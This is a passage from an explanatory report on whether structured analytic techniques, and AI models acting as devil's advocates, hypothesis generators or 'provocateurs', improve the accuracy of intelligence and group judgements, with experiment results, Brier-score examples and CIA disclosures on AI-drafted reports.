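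| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the facts separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
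| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training clearly changed how the analysts worked but did not make them more accurate. In the trained group, 36 per cent chose the correct answer, Conda, compared with 33 per cent of the untrained group and the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Few of the trained analysts used population shares, probably because the method has no step for them.

Most trained analysts also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 decided by the negative scores alone, as their training required, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. So this was a test of the method as analysts use it. An intelligence service could object that the analysts should have followed the instructions, but analysts who followed them exactly would still have ignored the population shares.

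The trained group was also less consistent. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts who used a scoring rule and whose consistency the researchers could judge. Inconsistency is easy because the method doesn't define the boundary between −1 and −2. Analysts can therefore agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against one hypothesis and that three reports count more heavily against another. They all score the first hypothesis at −5. One analyst gives −2 to each of the three heavier reports, scores the second hypothesis at −6 and favours the first. Another gives −2 to only two of them and gets a tie at −5. The third reserves −2 for reports that nearly disprove a hypothesis, so she scores the second at −3 and favours it.

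### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The analysts also gave a separate probability for each tribe. The four answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they added up to 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the trained group. The trained group's answers missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, and the untrained group's by 21. Numbers picked at random would have missed by an average of 33.

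The gap between the groups may be due to chance. The data are compatible with any effect of training from a 2-point reduction in average error to an 11-point increase. With only 50 analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but a large benefit on this problem is unlikely.

Training did help the analysts see which facts were useful. Their ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of it, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. However, trained analysts who rated the facts well gave no better probabilities than those who rated them badly. The researchers suggested that analysts using the method assess each item of evidence carefully but then combine the items with a crude rule. That would fit the research Zlotnick cited on combining evidence.

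Simple arithmetic did more good than the training. Suppose an analyst gives the tribes 50, 30, 60 and 40 per cent, in the order of the tables. These add up to 180 instead of 100, so we subtract 20 from each to get 30, 10, 40 and 20. The average error falls from 20 points to 11. When the researchers corrected all 50 analysts' answers in a similar way, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. When they also averaged the corrected answers across the group, it fell to 9. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave most of that benefit.

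Some of this improvement came from averaging itself, which pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and the correct probabilities were fairly moderate. Averaging random answers also reduced the error. An analyst who answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have missed by only 13.5 points. One who ignored the 12 facts and copied the population shares would have missed by 9.5, but would have named the wrong tribe as most likely. However, averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do, so the analysts' answers did contain some knowledge.

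These corrections are easy to apply and need no critic. But they work only on probabilities that someone has written down, and they cannot uncover a fact that everyone has overlooked, such as the field hospitals the Marovia team missed.

Supporters of the method can reasonably object that the problem was too tidy. The analysts were given all four hypotheses, exact percentages and a captive who, in the story, had taken a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why the method should do better on murkier problems when it fails on an easy one. That goes too far, because a grid might help analysts think of neglected hypotheses or spot a doubtful source, and the tribe problem tested neither.

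Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to RAND, one published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000 found that structured hypothesis testing made military intelligence analysts markedly more accurate on one problem but had little effect on another. A later test with 24 people found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among those with no experience of analysis. The experienced analysts had shown less of the bias to begin with.

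### The Brier score and overcorrection

The captive had no actual tribe, so the researchers could only compare the analysts' answers with the correct probabilities. For real forecasts, where nobody knows the correct probability but the event eventually happens or doesn't, the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Researchers average B over many forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

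Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts at 80 per cent and eight of the events happen. The forecasts for those eight events each score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the other two each score (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, so the average is 0.16. If a devil's advocate had persuaded the analyst to lower every forecast to 60 per cent, the average would have been 0.20, which is worse. But if only six of the ten events had happened, the same advice would have improved the average from 0.28 to 0.24.

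In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a similar argument about structured techniques in general. Many biases have an opposite, as when people are overconfident or underconfident, or cling to a first impression or drop it too readily. The designers mostly had one side of each pair in mind, so their techniques push analysts toward the other side and have no step for deciding when to stop. A well-calibrated analyst can end up too cautious as a result. They also warned that splitting a judgement into many small subjective steps can make it less consistent, and Dhami and colleagues think their own results support that warning.

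The evidence for overcorrection is more indirect. Mandel and Alan Barnes reported in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent removed much of the problem. This does not show that the techniques caused the underconfidence, and the tribe experiment did not show a technique turning overconfidence into underconfidence. Trained analysts in that experiment were much more likely to leave two or more tribes tied, which might reflect too much caution or just the use of a five-point scale.

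Defenders of the techniques reply that the techniques are meant to make reasoning visible, so that colleagues and readers can challenge it. Artner and colleagues compare analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent but don't have to predict who will win. On this view, a technique can be worthwhile even if it never improves a Brier score.

Visible reasoning is useful only if it is the reasoning that led to the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own final grid, so a colleague checking one of those grids would not have been checking the analyst's real reasons. Every untrained analyst whose working the researchers could follow reached a conclusion that matched it. This was a single test with fairly new analysts, but it weakens what should be the strongest part of the defence, that the grid makes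 an analyst's reasoning visible.

### Better-reasoned reports

*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports the techniques' most favourable result with professional analysts. The researchers built an online platform where groups reason together and draft a report, using a new structured technique called Contending Analyses. They then tested whether groups of analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on the platform than the analysts did with their organisations' normal methods and tools.

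Reports from the platform scored an average of 1.37 standard deviations higher than ordinary reports, a very large difference by the usual conventions of psychology. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen report from the platform would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83 per cent of the time.

The score measured the quality of the reasoning in the report, not whether its conclusion was true. Good reasoning probably makes a true conclusion more likely, but a group can reason carefully from a false report, and an analyst can explain a correct hunch badly. The study also tested the platform and the technique together. People working in groups can correct each other and share the effort, so the result does not show how much the technique contributed. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the study, which shows that the services were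 willing to fund a test, though they chose one that measured reasoning rather than accuracy.

### Language models that generate hypotheses

The analysts in the tribe experiment had a complete list of hypotheses. In real work, analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and if the true one is missing from the grid, no scoring rule can identify it. A language model might help at this step, since it can suggest a dozen explanations in seconds, including some that an analyst might not raise for fear of looking silly to colleagues.

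*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on proposing explanations worth investigating. Its 988 cases came from research papers, investigation reports and professional blogs in six fields, including finance, computer operations and safety investigation, but not intelligence. AI agents removed the experts' conclusions from the cases and left the facts that had come before them. For a case with sudden server errors and incomplete logs, for example, a good answer would name several possible faults and ways to check for each.

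A different AI model judged the sets of hypotheses two at a time on qualities such as how well they were grounded in the facts, how insightful they were and how distinct they were from each other. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for whichever came first. The researchers turned the results into ratings much like those used in chess, starting at 1,500. They also included in the comparisons a reference set of hypotheses that AI agents had extracted from the experts' finished documents.

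| Entrant | Average rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,654 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,653 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,631 | 71% |
| Reference hypotheses from experts' documents | 1,591 | 58% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,583 | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5 (lowest) | 1,290 | 9% |

Three models beat the reference set, and stronger models have come out since. In safety investigation, probably the closest of the six fields to intelligence work, the reference set beat every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

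Zhong and colleagues also ran the models as agents that could use structured analytic techniques as skills. The effects varied by model, so the techniques were not a general improvement. Results with human analysts are also mixed, but the reasons may be quite different, since a model may follow all the steps that a busy analyst would skip and still gain nothing from them.

The ratings describe how good a set of hypotheses looked to an AI judge. The researchers report that the rankings agreed strongly with human experts' judgement, which makes it less likely that the AI judge simply preferred a certain style of writing. But human experts can also prefer a plausible explanation to a true one. A more useful test for intelligence work would take cases in which investigators later established the cause and count how often each model had listed it. Researchers would also need to count the false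 explanations, because a model that lists fifty possibilities will usually include the right one but waste a lot of the analyst's time.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes software that comes closer to an intelligence analyst's task. In one example, an analyst writes two competing judgements about the next five years, and the system helps compare both with a collection of documents. Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model, maps the arguments in the documents, and GPT-5.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, handles the conversation with the analyst. The designers evaluated the system by working through scenarios in intelligence, law and medicine and asking experts for feedback. This can show whether the tool meets a need that analysts recognise. Testing whether it improves their judgements would require giving analysts questions with known answers and letting only half the analysts use it.

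### What the CIA has disclosed

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human took part, while *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account from the organisation that hosted Ellis's speech, calls the report "AI-assisted". The difference matters because an AI critic is more likely to share a report's errors if an AI wrote it.

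Ellis also said that the CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgements are a paper's conclusions, and drafting them requires some of that thinking. An analyst given a draft may edit it instead of working out an independent view.

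Comparing a draft with the standards is a limited kind of criticism. An AI could point out that the Marovia paper gives no level of confidence or considers no alternatives, yet miss that all three reports of soldiers going home came from one newspaper. Official scoring has already tempted human analysts to "check the box", and an AI that drafts a paper and then checks it against the same standards could satisfy every one within seconds without correcting a wrong conclusion.

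*AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that Ellis also expects AI to help analysts test their conclusions, a use closer to devil's advocacy. It adds that analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The article lists open questions, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves. Even so, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, in remarks quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

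Writers within the profession disagree about whether the greater danger is moving too slowly or too quickly. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former CIA senior analyst William Schlickenmaier, proposes investments and policy changes to rebuild intelligence work around software, and warns that the services could otherwise become obsolete before they know it. *Judgment Under Tempo*, by Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward quick, readable work gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Both essays appeared in the September 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal.

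Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If that is right, a service could adopt AI, see no rise in mistakes for a year or two and wrongly conclude that its judgement was unharmed. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, the third essay, starts from the idea that decision-makers cannot observe a foreign government's deliberations themselves, so they delegate both the observing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. When an analyst then delegates part of the sense-making to an AI, the decision-maker has even less chance to check it.

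The CIA does not appear to have published any results on whether AI criticism makes its judgements more accurate. Secrecy only partly explains this, because services can score forecasts without revealing their subjects. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner did so in 2018 with a classified prediction market, in which American analysts gave probabilities for future events and could see the combined estimate. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the services had made by conventional analysis. A service could test an AI critic in much the same way, using Brier scores.

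## Experiments with an AI devil's advocate in group decisions

Researchers outside the intelligence services have tested AI critics on groups of paid volunteers. The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a professorship. Some of the groups had an AI system in their chat with three tasks, one of which was to play devil's advocate. Of these groups, 56.5 per cent agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without the system.

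### How the system decided when to object

This was a hidden-profile task. Each of the three candidates had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. All three group members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that nobody else had. Based only on the six attributes each member saw, A was the best choice for one member, B for another and C for the third, so they had to pool their information to find that A was best.

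The system relied on GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and worked in four steps:

1. The software checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages.
2. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible replies from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. The options were a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate's challenge.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that reply, in fewer than 75 words.
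4. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the reply and started again.

The researchers instructed GPT-5 to give a challenge a high score when all three members agreed quickly, without exploring alternatives or raising objections. It was to give a low score if members already disagreed, if nobody had proposed a candidate, or if the system had challenged the group recently. Each challenge had to name the group's favourite and give strong reasons for choosing a rival.

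GPT-5 received only the ratings that participants mentioned, so its input did not identify the best candidate, but it did include the names of the attributes, such as mentorship and teaching. The version that addressed the whole group was also told which member had information on which attributes. An AI critic in a real team will seldom have such information about who holds the missing facts. This advantage was probably not decisive, because a version that advised each member privately received only the names of that member's own attributes and did just as well.

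This system could stay silent, unlike an advocate who must always object, so its objections could be evidence of a mistake. But it objected based on how the group was talking, without direct evidence about whether the group's choice was wrong. Early agreement was a warning sign in the airline pilot experiment, but in ordinary work people often agree quickly because the answer is obvious.

### More right answers and more agreement

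Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for candidate A. They also report how much more often the AI groups voted unanimously for any candidate. We can work out the rest of this table from those odds ratios.

| Final vote | No AI (46 groups) | Private AI (46 groups) | Shared AI (46 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
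| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The rise in correct unanimous votes is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. With the two AI versions combined, the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of success of anywhere from 28 per cent to more than fivefold.

The table also shows that the groups without AI failed mostly by not agreeing. Among groups that did agree, 65 per cent were right without AI, 70 per cent with the private version and 68 per cent with the shared one. Unanimous mistakes became slightly more common with AI. This is surprising for a system that included a devil's advocate, which is usually meant to make agreement harder. Participants in both AI conditions also wrote nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice.

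How much the AI improved judgement therefore depends on how often the divided groups would have been right if forced to decide. If they had been right as often as the groups that agreed, about 30 of the 46 groups without AI would have succeeded, compared with about 32 in each AI condition. If they had been right only a third of the time, the figures would have been about 23 and 29. For an intelligence service, a divided group may be a good outcome, since analysts can report the disagreement in their paper. A devil's advocate is most needed when a group is unanimous and wrong, and this experiment provides no evidence that the AI made such mistakes rarer.

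Better sharing of information can explain only part of the gain. Groups with the shared AI mentioned an average of 2.3 private attributes of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with the private AI mentioned 1.9, which was not a reliable increase, yet they succeeded as often as groups with the shared AI. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private messages may have helped people accept facts that contradicted their first preference.

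The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Almost all participants with AI saw at least one summary, while 56 per cent of those with the private version and 76 per cent of those with the shared version saw a challenge. The summaries may account for most of the AI's effect, because GPT-5 was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had received so far, and participants knew that the candidate with the most was the right answer.

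To isolate the effect of the challenges, researchers would have to switch them off in randomly chosen groups and leave the summaries and nudges on. Comparing groups that were challenged with groups that were not would be inadequate, because the system challenged groups that agreed quickly, and those groups may already have differed from the others.

### When everyone starts with the same wrong answer

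The members of these groups began with different favourites, one of which was right. In the airline pilot experiment, groups that began this way also did fairly well, even though they had no AI. Intelligence services worry more about teams whose members all favour the same wrong answer.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested AI help in that harder situation. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured Eldoron, but each member's share favoured Myloria. Some groups had help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It asked people to share what they knew and kept a tally of pros and cons, but it did not act as a devil's advocate.

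| Help the group received | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| A written reminder to share information | 44% | 21% |
| An untrained human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts on average than groups with no help. They chose the best city slightly less often, but the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

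If the GPT-4o groups had added up the good and bad points their members mentioned, 63 per cent would have picked Eldoron, but only 23 per cent did, so missing facts were not the main problem. Points about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were more closely related to the final choice than points about the other cities. Alsobay and colleagues think people may have kept favouring the city they liked at first. A devil's advocate is supposed to correct this habit, but the study did not test one.

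Devil's advocacy may not explain why accuracy rose in one experiment and not in the other, because the two also differed in their models, group sizes, rules for timing messages and patterns of initial opinion. Participants choosing a professor knew exactly how to identify the best candidate, whereas those choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. All but 27 of the 281 groups choosing a city reported a unanimous decision, so the AI had little room to raise accuracy by helping divided groups agree.

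### Arguing against an AI or against the majority

The first experiment of this kind, Chiang, Lu and colleagues' *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), varied whose judgement the AI criticised, which neither of the other two did. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, which much stronger models have long since replaced, so its results are weak evidence of how persuasive an AI advocate can be today. The design still matters because it separated two choices that any developer has to make.

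The 120 groups, most with three members, predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group discussed eight defendants and saw a recommendation on each from RiskComp, a separate AI program that the researchers had built to be flawed. They trained it on data that included no Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes, and it did badly on such defendants.

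Some groups had no advocate. The others had an advocate that argued either against RiskComp's recommendation or against the prediction that most members had made before the discussion. In some of these groups, the advocate posted three short criticisms at the start and then stopped. In others, it took part in the discussion, replying when a participant gave reasons for the prediction it was meant to oppose.

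Of the four kinds of advocate that the researchers compared with no advocate, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp significantly raised accuracy. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If none of the four had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass that test would still be nearly one in five.

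No advocate significantly reduced over-reliance, meaning groups still followed RiskComp's wrong recommendations about as often as before. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data, for which its recommendations were better. GPT-3.5-turbo had RiskComp's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained it, so it could generate questions about whether the program was biased but not a warning that a defendant was unlike any in the training data. Such a warning would have been much more useful, because it gives people a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others.

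RiskComp was right on 56 per cent of the cases in the pool, so an advocate that always argued against it would have argued for the wrong answer more often than not. Groups could benefit only by judging the advocate's arguments case by case.

Advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may have been too weak to change people's minds, or that criticism of the members' view may have lowered their confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions with the interactive advocate were indeed shorter when it argued against the majority than when it argued against RiskComp. When the majority agreed with RiskComp, an advocate opposing either one had to argue for the same prediction, but only the advocate opposing the majority presented its case as criticism of the people in the discussion.

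This is not enough evidence to conclude that an AI advocate should always criticise an AI recommendation rather than the majority's view. Only 17 groups had the interactive advocate argue against the majority, so the experiment could have missed a benefit. The direct comparison between the two targets was also not statistically significant. In addition, an intelligence team may have no AI recommendation to criticise.

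Groups in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than groups without an advocate did. Members of management groups that used devil's advocacy in the 1980s were similarly less satisfied, despite making better decisions. A manager who chose among these AI systems by users' ratings of the discussion might reject the only one that helped.

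### A junior member's dissent in the AI's name

An AI advocate might also help a person who disagrees but is afraid to say so. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in Korea. The participants were split into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make a bold choice that would get noticed.

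The junior had a financial reason to conform. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the payments in an earlier report on the project, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. Seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won, while juniors expected 15,000 won and could get the other 5,000 only if the seniors approved. In the end everyone received the same amount.

Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. GPT-4o kept posting its own counterarguments too, so that the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior. The seniors did not know that the junior could send these messages.

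Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) described the relay in *Amplifying Minority Voices* before testing it. They expected it to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments only | AI also relayed the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
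| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI only offered counterarguments, junior members felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. One said that because of the AI's objections, they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. Another said its arguments had made the atmosphere more fluid.

With the relay, juniors participated slightly more, typing an average of 709 characters instead of 578, but they did not send more messages. The increase in typing was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The fall in juniors' sense of safety was much clearer.

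The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hurt the junior only when the AI was presenting the junior's own idea rather than an argument GPT-4o had made up, because the junior watched the seniors dismiss the idea and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Juniors also had to work out what to send while following the main discussion, and then wait up to eight messages for it to appear. One junior found that the rewording made the idea sound too formal.

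Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact scores are uncertain. The earlier report is not independent confirmation, because its 12 groups appear to be the ones that received only counterarguments in the 2026 paper. Seniors in a real office would also probably know about the relay. They might then take the AI's objections more seriously, but in a team with one junior they would have a good idea who had raised them.

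The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Across all conditions, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. An AI can therefore make dissenters feel better about a discussion without giving them much influence over the result. One junior thought the group might as well decide without the AI if the decision would be the same.

An AI relay might work better for facts than for opinions. Suppose a junior analyst on the Marovia team sees that the northern corps has ordered two field hospitals. If an AI passes this on, colleagues can look up the order, regardless of who noticed it. If it passes on the analyst's opinion that the general is ambitious, colleagues have little to check and may want to know whose judgement it is. Nobody has tested this difference, and the tasks in the experiment depended mainly on how much risk people were willing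 to take.

### Timing and interruptions

Developers can make an AI advocate object at fixed intervals or when something in the discussion calls for it. Both approaches caused problems in these experiments.

| Experiment | When the AI posted | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | At the start, or in reply to messages supporting its target | Repeated arguments and late replies |
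| Lee and colleagues | After every eight messages | Juniors had to wait for their point to appear |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | Interruptions and a sense of being rushed |
| Córdova and colleagues | When its score for a message was above 70 | Some people disliked getting private messages that others could not see |

Groups can start to ignore an AI devil's advocate that keeps objecting. When GPT-3.5-turbo repeated an argument, one participant told the group to "let the devil dance by its own". Others mocked it when it kept asking them to consider information that nobody had. It also took several steps to write a reply, so its objections sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. A senior in the Korean experiment said that the AI was a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion continued.

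The system with GPT-5 avoided some of these problems by discarding late messages and giving a challenge a lower score if it came soon after the last one. This may have contributed to its success, but no experiment has tested timing separately. The closest comparison is between advocates that posted only at the start and those that replied throughout, but they also differed in what they wrote and how often. Averaged over both targets, replying throughout made no significant difference to accuracy. A proper test would give groups equally good objections either at fixed intervals or at moments the AI chose.

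### Social costs and assigned dissent

Chiang and colleagues argue that people who play devil's advocate may half-heartedly defend a view they do not hold, and may worry that the group will reject them. They suggest that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making any member feel unsafe.

The word "genuine" is hard to justify, since their software assigned the model a side to oppose in every case, just as Nemeth's role-players were assigned theirs. But an AI could still spare people the social consequences of objecting, even if nobody believes its dissent is sincere.

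Junior participants felt less marginalised when GPT-4o raised its own objections, and none of them had to risk a bonus to raise those objections themselves. In the experiment on choosing a professor, participants with and without AI gave similar ratings of their workload and of how well their group worked together.

An AI may also press people when a human would hold back. In the experiment on choosing a city, GPT-4o singled out one member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. This fits the prediction that, of the possible weaknesses of human advocates, lack of effort is the least likely to carry over to machines. Using an AI spares a human advocate the embarrassment of confronting someone, but some participants still felt pressured or singled out. In the groups that predicted reoffending most accurately, teammates gave each other lower ratings,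 which may be another drawback of this kind.

Other results suggest that people discount an AI's dissent. Seniors said that the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person, and the advocates that argued against the majority did not improve decisions. In the relay, the objection came from a junior who had a reason to hold it, but the seniors saw only a machine that objected every eight messages, so the junior's dissent looked assigned. This protected the junior's identity but also hid the fact that a colleague disagreed, which is one of the main reasons to take an objection seriously.

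The advantage and the weakness may both arise because no person stands behind an AI's objection. Nobody suffers for the objection, but a group can also ignore it without offending anyone. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring every member to write a short reply to a counterargument before the group decides. That would make objections harder to ignore, though members could treat the replies as a formality.

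These experiments do not show how much less influence an AI's objection has than a person's. None of them gave groups the same objection under different labels, as Nemeth did with human dissenters, or tested whether an AI advocate makes people bolster their original view. Researchers could use a task with a known answer and attribute identical objections to a colleague who believes them, a colleague playing devil's advocate, or an AI. They could then measure whether the label changes how often groups are right, as well as how seriously they take the objection.

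## Experiments with AI-generated provocations for people working alone

A person working alone with an AI has no colleague to raise objections. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the AI should raise them itself, acting as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant. In practice, the AI writes provocations, which are short criticisms or alternatives that appear beside a piece of work to make its author think again.

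### Why an assistant should also provoke

Sarkar's main example is a real exchange in which a history professor asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replied that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a contradictory figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. The reply is mostly accurate, but a historian would ask who formed this consensus, what sources they used and how other accounts differ. A reader without that training might accept the answer as given, so Sarkar would like the AI to supply such questions with it. An AI provocateur would also ask where the user's own argument is weak, what it assumes, and whether the task is worth doing.

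This proposal responds to the worry that people stop examining work once an AI has drafted it. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) are more concerned about drafts with no obvious mistakes than about factual errors, because developers know several ways to reduce those errors. People tend to accept an answer that is good enough, so they may never ask what an accurate summary emphasises or leaves out. They will have even less reason to ask as AI improves and they can safely hand over more work.

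There is some evidence that people think less critically when they use AI. Sarkar and colleagues cite several studies in which people who used AI produced more similar work. This similarity does not prove that people stopped thinking, since they may have converged on a good answer. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, warns that people may think less critically when they have little confidence in their own knowledge or a lot of confidence in AI. It describes ongoing experiments to find which features of AI output cause this.

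Sarkar's hope that provocations will help comes largely from research in education. In 1988 Gavriel Salomon reported lasting improvements in reading comprehension among students who had used software that periodically displayed questions, such as what image they had formed from a text. But students are there to learn, whereas employees usually want to finish the job. Sarkar accepts that these results may not carry over to professional work, and that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users".

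Sarkar and colleagues also limit the proposal to questions of judgement. Where an AI's output contains a clear error, they think people need software that helps them find and fix it rather than a provocation. Questions of fact and judgement are harder to separate in intelligence work. In the Marovian example, the fact that all three reports of soldiers going home came from one newspaper came to light only because an advocate questioned the evidence.

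### A prototype that criticises its own suggestions

Sarkar and colleagues built a prototype for shortlisting, which means picking a few items from a long list. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested a version of it. It works in five steps:

1. The user loads a spreadsheet and states an aim. In one example the spreadsheet lists charities' grant applications, and the aim is to prioritise children.
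2. A language model proposes up to five criteria. One looks for words such as "children", "youth" and "families", and another favours larger grants.
3. The model adds a provocation to each criterion. It warns that the keywords may exclude grants that help children indirectly, and suggests adding words such as "school" and "playground". It also warns that larger grants may not do more for children.
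4. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and can change the importance the model has given each one.
5. The model decides which applications meet each criterion. The software gives an application 1 point for each criterion of high importance that it meets, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low, then ranks the totals.

Provocations can change which application ranks higher. Suppose one charity asks for a large sum to build a playground but never uses the word "children", while another asks for a small sum and does use it. If keywords have high importance and size has medium importance, the playground application scores 0.66 and the other scores 1. A user who accepts both provocations will add "playground" to the keywords and lower the importance of size. The playground application then scores 1.33 and ranks above the other.

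This is a direct case of an AI criticising a conclusion it helped to produce. In the instructions that Drosos and colleagues published, a single request covers a criterion, its importance and its provocation, so the model criticises the criterion immediately after writing it. Each provocation concerns one criterion, so none reviews the list as a whole, though one participant wanted a final provocation that did.

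The instructions also require the model to suggest a case where the opposite criterion would be better, "even if there is no risk". Every criterion therefore gets a criticism, so users have to judge each criticism by its content, as they would with any critic who must always object.

### What 24 people did with the provocations

Drosos and colleagues recruited 24 spreadsheet users. Half saw provocations, and half used the same software without them. In a 90-minute session, each person shortlisted either charities for grants or bad films for a family film night, and talked aloud while working.

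| Measure | With provocations | Without provocations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions taken in the software | 155 | 152 |
| Self-rated reflection, standard questionnaire (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Self-rated reflection on work with AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.04 |

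Shortlists varied more with provocations, as expected if people relied less on the AI's first suggestions, but people rated themselves as slightly less reflective. Neither difference is statistically significant. With only 12 people in each group, the study had a 47 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect, so it does not show that provocations have no effect.

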